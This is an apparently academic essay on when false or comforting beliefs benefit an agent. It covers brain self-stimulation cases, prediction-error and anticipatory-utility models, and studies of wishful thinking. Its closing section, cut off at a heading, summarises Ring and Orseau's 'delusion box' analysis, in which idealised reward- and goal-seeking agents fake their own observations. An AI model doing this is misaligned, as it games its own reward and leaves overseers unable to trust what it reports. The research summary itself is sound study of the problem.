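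A few people have had similar electrodes. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to stimulate them. The group did not report that he had consented. Also in 1963, Heath reported on two patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* and concluded that people will stimulate their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Another of Heath's patients, known as B-19, described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever someone took the device away. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported sexual arousal in 54 patients after stimulating the septal region, but researchers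 disagree about whether the stimulation gave pleasure or only a craving for more.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she left the current on at 75 percent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. According to the report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she never reached orgasm this way. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She continued despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

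### Why a wire makes accurate beliefs valuable

None of these animals or people needed to believe anything false for the current to work. The woman knew that her sensations came from an electrode, and knowing this did not weaken them. This is the main difference between a goal like high dopamine and a goal like believing that one is important.

Suppose an agent cares only about how much dopamine its brain releases over the next year. The low setting on its brain stimulator will reliably release 6 units. The high setting will release 10 if the electrode is in the right place, but 0 if it is not, because the current will destroy the cells. The agent has a credence of 0.5 that the electrode is in the right place. Without more information, the low setting has an expected utility of 6 and the high setting has 5, so the agent should choose the low one. If it could have a free brain scan first,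 it would use the high setting if the scan showed the electrode was in the right place and the low setting otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. A pill that made it certain that the electrode was in the right place would make it choose the high setting, and lower its expected utility to 5.

Good's theorem applies here just as it does to the gardener, because for a given setting and electrode position, the amount of dopamine is the same whatever the agent believes. Although its goal is internal, the agent has the same reasons as the gardener to want accurate beliefs. It should want to know how long its battery will last, whether its brain will adapt to the current, whether anyone plans to take the device away, and which doses are dangerous, since its brain will release no more dopamine if it dies. By this standard, the rats that nearly starved were poor dopamine maximisers,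 because they could have pressed the pedal for much longer if they had stopped to eat.

The agent would also refuse to be deceived about its own success. If a pill made the agent certain that its dopamine was high but actually lowered the level, taking the pill would be the gardener's mistake. Wanting to *believe* that one's dopamine is high is a different and odd goal.

A drug might still distort the agent's beliefs as a side effect. *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* reports that people expected more pleasure from future events they had imagined while on L-DOPA. An agent that became similarly optimistic about its supply of the drug might use it up too quickly, so it should plan its doses before taking the first one.

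Belief could become useful again if the agent had no wire or drug. On the prediction-error theory, falsely expecting a reward would produce a burst of dopamine, then a dip when the reward didn't come. In the monkey example, if the light came on and the monkey wrongly expected juice, the error would be +1, then −1 when no juice came. With γ = 1, the errors over an episode add up to the total reward minus the reward expected at the start, because every rise in expectation along the way cancels out later. So false hope halfway through would not raise the sum of the errors, but starting with low expectations would.

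### When the goal is a pleasant surprise

An agent might value prediction error itself and want rewards to be better than it expected. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* distinguishes good and bad surprises about reward from surprise in perception, where people tend to feel better when they predict correctly. An agent that wanted only to predict correctly would have a very different goal from one that wanted better rewards than it expected.

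Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time. An agent that correctly expects 0.5 gets an error of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, for an average of zero. If it always expected 0.2, it would receive the same rewards, but its errors would be +0.8 and −0.2, for an average of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 per step.

An accurate forecaster can't raise its average prediction error by choosing better rewards. If the agent found a source that gave a reward of 1 every time, it would soon expect 1, and its average error would return to zero. The agent is worse off than the man who wants to believe he is important, since he can at least try to become important. To get positive errors on average, the agent has to expect too little. For example, it could wrap itself a present, but it would have to forget doing so before opening it.

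Pessimism doesn't last if the agent keeps learning. Suppose that after each step, it moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received, so its learning rate is 0.1. If it starts at 0.2, its average error is 0.3 on the first step, 0.27 on the second and 0.243 on the third. After 22 steps, the average has fallen below a tenth of its original size. The whole expected gain is

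0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9² + … = 0.3/0.1 = 3

The same total follows from the learning rule, because each unit of error raises the expectation by 0.1, and the expectation has to rise by only 0.3 on average before it is accurate.

To gain more than 3, the agent must interfere with its own learning. Lowering its learning rate to 0.01 would raise its total expected gain to 30. If it stopped learning completely, it would gain 0.3 per step for as long as the rewards continued. It could instead reset its expectation to 0.2 after every seven steps, which would give it about 0.22 per step. An agent that always expected to lose 10 would gain 10.5 per step, and the goal sets no limit on how pessimistic the agent should become.

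If the agent values the brain's error signal itself, rather than actually getting more than it expected, it could use a wire to produce that signal directly. Suppose a drug did the same, with each dose producing a signal of +1 regardless of what the agent expected. The agent would then have no reason to be pessimistic. But with a learning rate of 0.1, each dose would also raise the value it assigned to the drug by 0.1, so after 100 doses the value would have risen by 10 and would still be climbing. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a disputed theory that addiction involves prediction errors without limit, which would help explain why people go on wanting a drug they no longer enjoy.

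People might describe any of three goals as wanting dopamine. Suppose again that a reward of 1 arrives half the time. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread an agent feels now about what it expects to happen later. In this simple case, it equals the expected reward.

| Goal | Utility if it expects 0.2 | If it expects 0.5 | If it expects 0.8 | Belief the goal favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
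| A high level, from a wire | 10 | 10 | 10 | Accurate, to use the wire well |
| Pleasant anticipation | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Too hopeful |
| Pleasant surprise | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Too gloomy |

An agent that valued anticipation and surprise equally would get 0.5 whatever it expected, because it would lose in disappointment what it gained from hope. It should be too hopeful if it cared more about anticipation, and too gloomy if it cared more about surprise.

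### How expectations affect people's happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how much each of these matters to people. They gave 26 people £20 each and asked them to choose 150 times between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated their current happiness. On average they finished with £28.51 but were no happier than at the start.

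The best model of their ratings was

happiness = baseline + *w*₁ × certain rewards + *w*₂ × expected value of gambles + *w*₃ × prediction errors

Each term is a sum over past choices, with recent choices counting for more. For the average participant, £1 received five choices ago had 8 percent of the effect of £1 received just now. All three weights were positive, so people enjoyed both having good prospects and doing better than expected. But *w*₃ was larger than *w*₂. A higher expectation raises the second term and lowers the prediction error by the same amount, so its overall effect was negative once the outcome was known. A prize of £0 made people happier if they could have lost £2, and less happy if they could have won £2.

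Anticipation alone also affected happiness. In another version with 21 people, half of the gambles ended without revealing the outcome, and gambles with better prospects still made people happier. The main pattern also appeared among 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results in a preregistered replication in 2021, according to FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications.

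The link to dopamine is less certain. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that receives many dopamine signals, varied with expectations and prediction errors much as happiness did. However, this activity did not statistically account for the effect of prediction errors on happiness, and these brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine.

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) then studied people who had to learn the odds. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. In a stable version, the better car won 80 percent of the time, and in a volatile version the cars swapped odds every 20 races. The points for a win varied at random, and participants could see them in advance. Happiness depended on whether people won and how likely they had thought a win was, but hardly on how many points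 they got. This suggests that an agent like us would gain more happiness from underestimating its chances of winning than from underestimating the prize.

We can estimate how much happier lower expectations would make someone from Blain and Rutledge's weights. In the stable version, the weight was 0.74 for the expected probability of winning and 1.32 for the prediction error, so the overall weight of expectation was 0.74 − 1.32 = −0.58. Someone who expected a 0.2 chance of winning instead of 0.5 would be 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17 standard deviations happier after the race, or about 4 points on a scale of 100. In the volatile version, the weights were 0.94 and 1.14, and the gain would be only 1.5 points. Winning, by comparison, left people nearly 30 points happier than losing. The effects of successive races in the stable version would add up to about 10 points if someone could remain that pessimistic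 throughout, which would require her not to learn from the results.

Even these small gains are uncertain. In the volatile version, a simpler model that ignored expectations and counted only wins and losses predicted happiness equally well. Rutledge and colleagues' participants also knew the true odds of every gamble, so their low expectations accurately reflected poor gambles. Neither experiment tested whether falsely low expectations would have the same effect.

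### Bracing for bad news

People who brace for bad news lower their expectations so that the outcome will hurt less. Rutledge and colleagues suggest, for example, that passengers facing a one-hour delay would feel better overall if the airline had first told them there was a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay.

Suppose that each hour of expected delay lowers a passenger's happiness by 0.5 units and each hour of unexpected delay lowers it by 1. Without the warning, she loses 1 unit from the one-hour delay. If the warning makes her expect a delay of three hours on average, she loses 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units to dread, then gains 2 when the delay is two hours shorter than she expected. She ends up 0.5 units happier than she started, even though her flight is late.

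This calculation counts the dread only once, but people may have to wait a long time for news. Rutledge and colleagues point out that low expectations make people less happy until the outcome arrives. Suppose a student has a 0.5 chance of passing an exam and must wait ten days for her result. On each day, her happiness rises by half of her credence that she will pass, and on the last day it also changes by the full prediction error. If she lowers her credence to 0.2 for all ten days, she loses 1.5 units of happiness while she waits (10 × 0.5 × 0.3) and gains only 0.3 when the result arrives. If she lowers it only on the last day, she loses 0.15 and still gains 0.3. She should therefore stay hopeful for nine days and become pessimistic on the tenth. She would do better still to be certain of success for the first nine days, if she could still become pessimistic on the tenth.

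## How far it pays to hold false beliefs

The student waiting for her exam result was best off being certain of success for nine days, because she had no decisions to make while she waited. If she had been deciding whether to sign a lease near her new college, the same certainty could have done her more harm than good.

Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread an agent feels now about the future. Like ego utility, it comes directly from a belief, but the belief is about the agent's prospects rather than its merits. An investor who expects to be rich enjoys the prospect now, even if she never becomes rich. But she will probably also save and invest as if she were about to be rich. How optimistic she should be depends on how much she enjoys the prospect and how much she loses through worse decisions.

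### The best beliefs for an agent that looks forward

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) use two measures of how well an agent is doing. *Felicity* is how good the agent's life seems to it at a given moment, counting memories, present pleasures and expectations. The agent calculates felicity from its own beliefs, true or false, and chooses the acts that maximise it. *Well-being* is the agent's average felicity over its whole life, calculated with the true probabilities. The best beliefs are those that produce the highest well-being, given how the agent will act on them.

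In the simplest case, the agent acts in period 1 and gets the result in period 2. If Ê is an expectation under the agent's beliefs, E is an expectation under the true probabilities, and *u* is the utility of the result, then (leaving out discounting)

the agent's acts maximise Ê[*u*]

the best beliefs maximise ½Ê[*u*] + ½E[*u*]

The first half of the second line is the agent's anticipation in period 1, and the second half is the average value of the result in period 2. The true probabilities matter because they determine how often things go well, whatever the agent expects.

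In the model, the agent can't believe in impossible events, so it can be sure of winning a lottery only if it has a ticket. It acquires its beliefs once, at the start, and then updates them by Bayes' rule. It is unaware that its beliefs are distorted, so it can't work out the true probabilities by correcting for its own optimism.

Anticipation is the only reason to have false beliefs in this model. They never help anyone perform better, as they did for the gardener moving her rose, and any change they make to the agent's decisions lowers its well-being. So if anticipation didn't count, accurate beliefs would be best. For this reason, economists often assume that people have accurate beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker consider that assumption inconsistent, because it implies that people plan for future pleasures but don't enjoy looking forward to them.

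### How optimistic to be about a bet

Suppose an agent can stake any amount *x* between 0 and 1 on a project. Success is worth 2*x* − *x*² and failure is worth −*x*². The true chance of success is *p*, but the agent believes it is *q*. Its expected payoff, by its own estimate, is 2*qx* − *x*², which is highest when *x* = *q*, so it stakes *q*. An agent with a credence of 0.3 stakes 0.3, and one that is certain of success stakes 1.

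With a stake of *q*, the agent expects a payoff of *q*², but its true average payoff is 2*pq* − *q*². If λ is the weight of anticipation relative to the payoff itself, then its total utility is

λ*q*² + (2*pq* − *q*²) = 2*pq* − (1 − λ)*q*²

For λ below 1, this is highest at *q* = *p*/(1 − λ), or at *q* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows what happens if *p* is 0.3 and λ is 0.5.

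| Credence and stake | Average payoff | Anticipation × 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (accurate) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The agent does best to believe that success is twice as likely as it really is. Its average payoff is then zero, the same as if it had never heard of the project, but it has enjoyed looking forward to success. An agent that cared only about the payoff would want the accurate belief.

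A little optimism raises anticipation much more than it lowers the average payoff. If the agent overestimates its chances by *d*, its average payoff falls by *d*² and its weighted anticipation rises by λ(2*pd* + *d*²). For *d* = 0.01, the loss is 0.0001 and the gain is 0.00305, about 30 times as large. For *d* = 0.1, the gain is only 3.5 times the loss. The payoff is nearly flat around the best stake, whereas anticipation rises steadily with credence. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order cost. Brunnermeier and Parker show that small optimistic biases typically have this effect, so an agent that cares at all about anticipation should usually be at least slightly too hopeful.

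A project's importance does not by itself give the agent reason to be more accurate about it. If we multiply every payoff by 1,000, the pleasure of anticipation also becomes 1,000 times as large, and the best credence is still 0.6. The agent should be more accurate only if mistakes become more harmful relative to the pleasure of expecting success.

### When it pays to be certain

In this example, the agent should be certain of success if λ is at least 1 − *p*. This threshold is 0.1 for a project with a 0.9 chance of success and 0.7 for one with a 0.3 chance. Brunnermeier and Parker's main model weights both periods equally, so λ is 1 and total utility is 2*pq*. Certainty is then best whenever success is possible, however unlikely. If the chance is 0.01, an agent certain of success loses 0.98 on average, but its total utility is 0.02, compared with 0.0002 if its belief is accurate.

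How long the agent waits to learn the result also matters. Suppose it lives for ten periods and learns the result in the fifth. It anticipates the result for four periods, then experiences or remembers it for six. If memories don't fade, λ is 4/6, and the best credence for a project with a 0.3 chance of success is 0.9. If the result comes in the tenth period instead, λ is 9 and the agent should be certain of success. By this standard, people should have the most distorted beliefs about things they will learn only near the end of their lives, or never.

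Certainty is no longer the best belief to hold when it would lead to disaster. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model of investors, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as an investor's consumption approaches zero, so beliefs that would lead her to risk everything are never best for her, however pleasant they are.

The agent could also be certain of success without lowering its average payoff if somebody else chose the stake. Suppose a trustee always stakes 0.3 for it. The average payoff stays at 0.09, and an agent that is certain of success looks forward to 2 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.51. With λ at 0.5, its total is 0.09 + 0.255 = 0.345, nearly twice what it could achieve by choosing the stake itself. Brunnermeier and Parker don't allow an agent to do this alone, by enjoying one belief and acting on another. But people can sometimes make a decision first and become optimistic afterwards.

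### Optimism about one's own side of a bet

Brunnermeier and Parker use their model to explain why people who are otherwise careful with money buy lottery tickets. A ticket loses money on average, so someone with accurate beliefs would rather bet against it. But that bet already wins nearly every time, which leaves almost no room for optimism, while someone who buys the ticket can be optimistic about winning the jackpot.

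The best false belief can also be pessimistic. In one example, identical investors can buy or bet against a share that has a 0.75 chance of doing well. If they all had accurate beliefs, nobody would hold any of it. With the best beliefs, 78 percent of them think the chance is 0.82 and buy, while 22 percent think it is 0.38 and bet against it. The two beliefs produce the same well-being. The investors who bet against the share are pessimistic about it but optimistic about their own bets. Whether a belief is comforting therefore depends on what the person has at stake.

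### Denying danger at work

Akerlof and Dickens had already applied a similar idea to dangerous jobs in 1982. In Brunnermeier and Parker's summary of that model, workers choose an industry while their beliefs are accurate, but know that they will later play down the dangers to avoid living in fear. They may then fail to invest in safety.

Suppose a safe job is worth 10 to a worker and a dangerous one is worth 16 before counting the danger. The dangerous job has a 0.1 chance of an accident that would lower his utility by 40, and fear lowers it by 30 times his credence in an accident. Safety equipment costs 1 and halves the risk. If he keeps accurate beliefs and buys the equipment, the job is worth 16 − 1 − 2 − 1.5 = 11.5. If he convinces himself that there is no danger, he feels no fear but sees no point in buying the equipment, and the job is worth 16 − 4 = 12. So he should take the job and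 deny the danger. If the job were worth only 13 before counting the danger, denial would leave him with 9, and he should take the safe job. He can compare these options because he chooses while he still knows the risk.

He would do even better if his employer made him use the equipment, because he could then deny the danger and still be protected from it. The job would be worth 16 − 1 − 2 = 13. Like the trustee's stake, a safety rule removes a decision that his false belief would lead him to get wrong.

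### Distorting the same belief repeatedly

Brunnermeier and Parker's agent distorts its beliefs only once. *The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* (2024) considers an agent that distorts them repeatedly, each time assuming that it has never done so before and never will again. Koster explains in *Updating Priors* (2023), an earlier version of this work, that the agent treats its past beliefs as the truth.

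The bet shows how this can go wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and λ is only 0.1. Distorting once would raise the agent's credence to 0.33 and its total utility from 0.099 to 0.1. If the agent then mistakes 0.33 for the true chance, 0.37 seems to be the best credence, and it distorts again. After 12 such rounds, without any evidence, it is certain of success and its total utility is −0.3. Each step looked like a small improvement, but the agent would have done much better by keeping its accurate belief.

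Real agents receive evidence between rounds, which can pull their beliefs back toward the truth. *The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* concludes that this kind of naivety causes dogmatic optimism in less important areas, but persistent insecurity and fragile optimism in important ones. Naivety can also make an agent keep postponing information without ever deciding to do without it. An agent that remembered its earlier distortions could correct for them, as the house seller did when she remembered inflating her debts. But the paper argues that people must be somewhat naive about their past distortions, because otherwise we can't explain the evidence on motivated reasoning.

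The best belief to hold can also change as the result approaches. In *Dynamic beliefs*, Macera models someone who enjoys looking forward to a lottery but suffers when her hopes fall. If the prize is valuable enough, she should become less optimistic as the draw gets closer, for the same reason that the student did best to lower her hopes on the tenth day.

### When changing a belief is itself costly

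So far, the only cost of a false belief has been the bad decisions it leads to. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, add a cost of changing one's mind at all. Their agent chooses a new belief *r* to maximise

(utility of believing *r*) − κ × (distance of *r* from the old belief)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If κ is 0, the agent can believe whatever it likes. As κ grows without limit, the agent becomes unable to change its mind. The utility of a belief can depend on how well it explains the evidence as well as how pleasant it is.

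Suppose the agent's credence in some good news is 0.3, it has no new evidence, and the pleasure of the belief equals its credence. The best new belief multiplies the old odds by *e* raised to the power 1/κ. If κ is 1, the odds rise from 3:7 to about 1.16:1, which is a credence of 0.54. If κ is 10, the credence rises only to 0.32. Two agents with opposite wishes can come to disagree after seeing the same evidence. If both start at 0.5, the evidence favours neither side, and κ is 1, they end up at 0.73 and 0.27. Hyland and Albarracin find this kind of polarisation in simulations, and it shrinks as the penalty for changing one's mind grows.

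The model doesn't include decisions that depend on the belief, so it penalizes a comforting change in a belief about the weather on Mars as much as an equally large change in a belief about whether a car's brakes work. The penalty can also keep the agent from accepting the truth if its old belief was wrong. The model is better suited to explaining why people resist changing their minds than to working out which false beliefs are worth having.

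Foster and Frijters (2012), in *Optimism, Information, and Optimal Disinformation*, propose a different drawback of false beliefs, the mental effort of ignoring unwelcome information. In their model, the agent gives weight γ to enjoying an imagined future. It can improve its real prospects by working, at which it has talent α, and it can exaggerate them, which takes mental effort that depends on η. The best amount of work is αγ/2, and the best amount of exaggeration is γ/(2η). An agent that gives the imagined future twice as much weight should therefore work twice as hard and exaggerate twice as much.

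In Foster and Frijters's model, an agent may exaggerate how well things will turn out, but it knows how much its work will achieve. It therefore has the right reasons to work, so in this case false hope needn't lead to worse decisions. Foster and Frijters present this as an advantage over Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which optimists expect to be lucky and so save too little. In surveys of Australian students, Foster and Frijters also found that those who expected marks ten points higher rated their happiness about half a point higher on an 11-point scale. This is weak evidence that optimism makes people happy, because happy students may expect better marks.

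### Whether beliefs are something to choose

Leahy (2017) warns that, without some constraint, we can justify any choice of belief by saying it makes the believer happy. Brunnermeier and Parker answer that their model provides one, since the belief also has to lead to tolerable decisions. This works only if we know how much the agent cares about anticipation, because otherwise almost any degree of optimism will fit. In the bet with a true chance of 0.3, a credence of 0.4 fits a weight of 0.25 on anticipation, a credence of 0.6 fits a weight of 0.5, and certainty fits any weight of 0.7 or more.

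A related objection concerns revealed preference, the principle that economists should infer what people value from their choices. Suppose an agent stakes 0.6 on the project. It may have chosen a pleasant belief or made an ordinary mistake about its chances. Or it may know that the chance is 0.3 and enjoy gambling, at a rate of 0.6 units of utility per unit staked. We can't tell which from the stake alone. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler found a similar problem with choices about information, like those of the man with the admiring colleagues. Spiegler's *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics* (2008) examines models in which beliefs carry utility and discusses whether economists should use revealed preference to test them.

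Options that an agent never takes can also affect its utility. Suppose a bet has a 0.5 chance of success and pays 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the alternative is a sure 3. If anticipation and expected payoff count equally, the agent should be certain of success and take the bet, for a total of 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Add a reckless bet on the same event that pays 6 or loses 20. An agent certain of success would take the reckless bet, for a total of 6 − 7 = −1. It should therefore lower its credence to about 0.95, so that it still takes the ordinary bet, for a total of about 7.25. The reckless bet makes the agent worse off by limiting how optimistic it can safely be. In standard theory, an unchosen option can't make an agent worse off, so we can't describe this agent just by giving each option a fixed utility.

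These objections are more serious for a theory of how people behave than for an account of when a false belief is worth having, because an agent can care about anticipation even if its choices don't reveal it. But showing that people hold false beliefs for comfort requires evidence besides their choices, such as what they report believing when the truth is unpleasant.

The word "choose" is also misleading, because something in the agent has to respond to the true probabilities to find the best false belief, yet the agent itself must not know them. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that the process is unconscious, and that people think harder about their first hopeful impressions when mistakes would do more harm. In slides for *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2006) add that upbringing may shape people's initial beliefs. Either way, the model describes beliefs that would benefit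 an agent but doesn't show that the agent could adopt them on purpose.

### People at risk of Huntington disease

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene. A blood test that costs a few hundred dollars can show whether they carry it, but the disease has no cure. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) used a study that followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not been tested when they joined.

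Only about 7 percent took the genetic test over the next ten years. The rest were often much too optimistic. At each visit, a clinician who didn't know the participant's genetic status looked for early signs of the disease and didn't tell the participant the results. Untested people with unmistakable signs had at least a 99 percent chance of having the disease, but their average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent believed they had no chance of having it.

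Untested people also mostly behaved like people who knew they didn't carry the gene, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90 percent. People who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and were more likely to change their finances and leisure activities.

Oster and colleagues explain these results with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Being healthy and planning for it is worth 1, being ill and planning for it is worth 0, and making the wrong plans costs *L*. Anticipation has weight δ. An untested person can believe she is healthy, but a test would force her to accept the truth. For someone who would otherwise believe she is healthy, the value of a free test is

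*p* × (*L* − δ)

where *p* is her true chance of having the gene. If she has it, the test saves her from the wrong plans but takes away her comfort. If she doesn't, the test changes nothing, because she already believed she was healthy and planned accordingly.

Suppose *L* is 0.4 and δ is 0.3. At a risk of 0.5, the test is worth 0.05 to her, compared with 0.2 for someone who didn't care about anticipation. At a risk of 0.75, it is worth 0.075 to her. If the inconvenience of testing lowers her utility by 0.06, she should skip the test at the lower risk and take it at the higher one. This fits another of their findings, that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse. If δ were larger than *L*, she should never take it.

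The evidence is against the main rival explanation, that people avoid the test because it is costly or inconvenient. Only 20 percent of participants called the financial cost an important reason for not testing, while 60 percent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Testing was also only slightly more common in Canada, where people had less reason to fear losing their insurance. A model without anticipation also can't explain the optimistic beliefs, and it could explain the behaviour only if, for example, retiring too early were at least nine times as bad as retiring too late. But when Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, the answers were evenly split.

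Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease itself can prevent people from noticing their symptoms. Patients often overrate their own abilities but can rate other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they carried the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. These people could hardly have been protecting a belief that they didn't have the gene.

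This explanation fits one feature of the data better than Oster and colleagues' model does. In the model, the share of people who believe they have no risk should never rise as the true risk rises, yet it was highest among people with the clearest symptoms, whose brains the disease was most likely to have affected. People with few symptoms put their risk at about 40 percent on average, not far below the true 50 percent. Brain damage doesn't explain why so few of them took the test, though, and people avoid other tests too. In a study in Malawi, 20 percent of people didn't collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to do so.

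### Wishful thinking under threat of a shock

Field studies like this can't easily separate a wish to feel better from other causes of optimism. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, separated them by randomly changing which belief was comforting. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds, a left-leaning pattern meant a one in three chance of a painful electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right-leaning pattern did. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and their answers had no effect on the shocks.

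People recognised harmless patterns 72.3 percent of the time, but patterns that could bring a shock only 68.6 percent of the time. When they were unsure, they tended to see the pattern that would let them relax. Further experiments used different tasks and replaced the shocks with the threat of losing money.

| Threat or prize | Task | People | Lower accuracy for the unwelcome pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
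| Electric shock | Judge one tilted pattern | 60 | 4 points |
| Losing money | Judge one tilted pattern | 221 | 17 points |
| Losing money | Combine eight tilted patterns | 426 | 4 points |
| Losing money | Judge which colour of dot is more common | 407 | 8 points |
| Losing money | Judge one tilted pattern | 300 | 14 points |
| Winning money | Judge one tilted pattern | 300 | −5 points |

The last two rows come from one experiment in which the participants faced the same possible earnings. Some started with £16 and could lose 50 pence in each round, while others started with nothing and could win 50 pence. Only the possibility of losing made people see what they wanted to see. Those who could win were slightly too pessimistic, perhaps because they were hedging, since reporting the losing pattern gave them a chance of an accuracy bonus if they didn't win the prize. The difference between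 the two groups may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly used prizes, found little wishful thinking.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its drawbacks. They first set out a model much like Brunnermeier and Parker's, but with an added mental penalty for self-deception. It predicts less wishful thinking when the evidence is clear, when accuracy pays more, and when the threat is smaller. The first prediction was right. In the shock experiment, for instance, wishful thinking had an effect of about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 or 3 for the others.

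The other two predictions mostly failed. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from €1 to €20 had no significant effect on wishful thinking in the shock experiment, and neither did raising it from 5 pence to £10 in the task with eight patterns. People noticed the larger bonuses, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but had no significant effect on their wishful thinking. In the experiment where the bias was largest, it cost people about £0.87 in expected bonus, roughly what they could earn in ten minutes of online work.

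Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. In the task with coloured dots, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted the dots, and those who always counted showed very little of it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain limit but cannot go beyond it, and that clearer evidence moves this limit closer to the truth.

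If this is right, people adjust their false beliefs less finely than would be optimal in the model of the bet. The agent in that model becomes more accurate whenever mistakes matter more relative to anticipation. The participants seem to have been as hopeful as the evidence allowed. This habit could suit someone who can do nothing about a shock, but she might keep it when her beliefs guide important decisions.

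### Choosing between explanations

People may also shift their beliefs towards what they want to be true without getting any utility from the beliefs themselves. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) models people whose utility depends only on what is true, but whose preferences distort how they read the evidence. The distortion matters most when the same evidence has two competing explanations.

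In Qiao's experiment, a computer picked one of two carts and then one of the two urns in it, X or Y. Participants saw the colour of a ball from the chosen urn and estimated the probability that the urn was X. They didn't know which cart the computer had picked, and the same colour could be evidence for X in one cart and for Y in the other.

For example, suppose that in the first cart the X urn is 70 percent purple and the Y urn 30 percent, while in the second cart the X urn is 30 percent purple and the Y urn 74 percent. All four urns are equally likely, and the ball drawn is purple. The chance that it came from an X urn is 0.7 if it came from the first cart and 0.29 if it came from the second. A Bayesian takes both carts into account and gets 0.49. Someone who instead picks the cart that makes a purple ball more likely will pick the second (52 percent, against 50 percent for the first). If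 she wants the urn to be X, a small bias in favour of the first cart would make her switch and raise her credence in X from 0.29 to 0.7.

Qiao classified over 60 percent of participants as Bayesians and about 17 percent as people who pick the best explanation. When urn X paid more than urn Y, the average credence in X rose by 1.7 percentage points. It rose by 8.4 points among those who pick the best explanation, but by only 0.5 points among the Bayesians. Qiao also expected the effect to be larger when the two explanations fitted almost equally well, as in the example. It was larger in those cases, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether switching between explanations caused the difference between the two groups.

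An agent like Qiao's gets no pleasure from expecting the money, so distorting its beliefs can only make its decisions worse. Like the gardener, it should want accurate beliefs.

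## Formal agents that can control what they observe

The people in these experiments could misread evidence they had already received, but some agents could also change the evidence before it arrives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which agents would do this if they had a "delusion box", a device for altering their own observations.

At every step, an agent with a delusion box acts on the world and writes a program for the box. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes observations on unchanged. An agent that wanted to see roses could write a program that outputs pictures of roses regardless of what is in front of its camera.

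Ring and Orseau's agents are versions of AIXI, an idealised learning agent. Each one starts with a prior probability for every environment that a computer program could produce. It rules out environments that conflict with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but it shows what an agent with a given goal would do if nothing limited its intelligence. The agents differ in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to later steps.

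| Agent | Utility | What it could make the box show | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | A reward of 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | The shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal | Yes, if faking is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Anything predictable | Yes |
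| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more environments its evidence rules out | Nothing useful | Not consistently |

### When each agent uses the box

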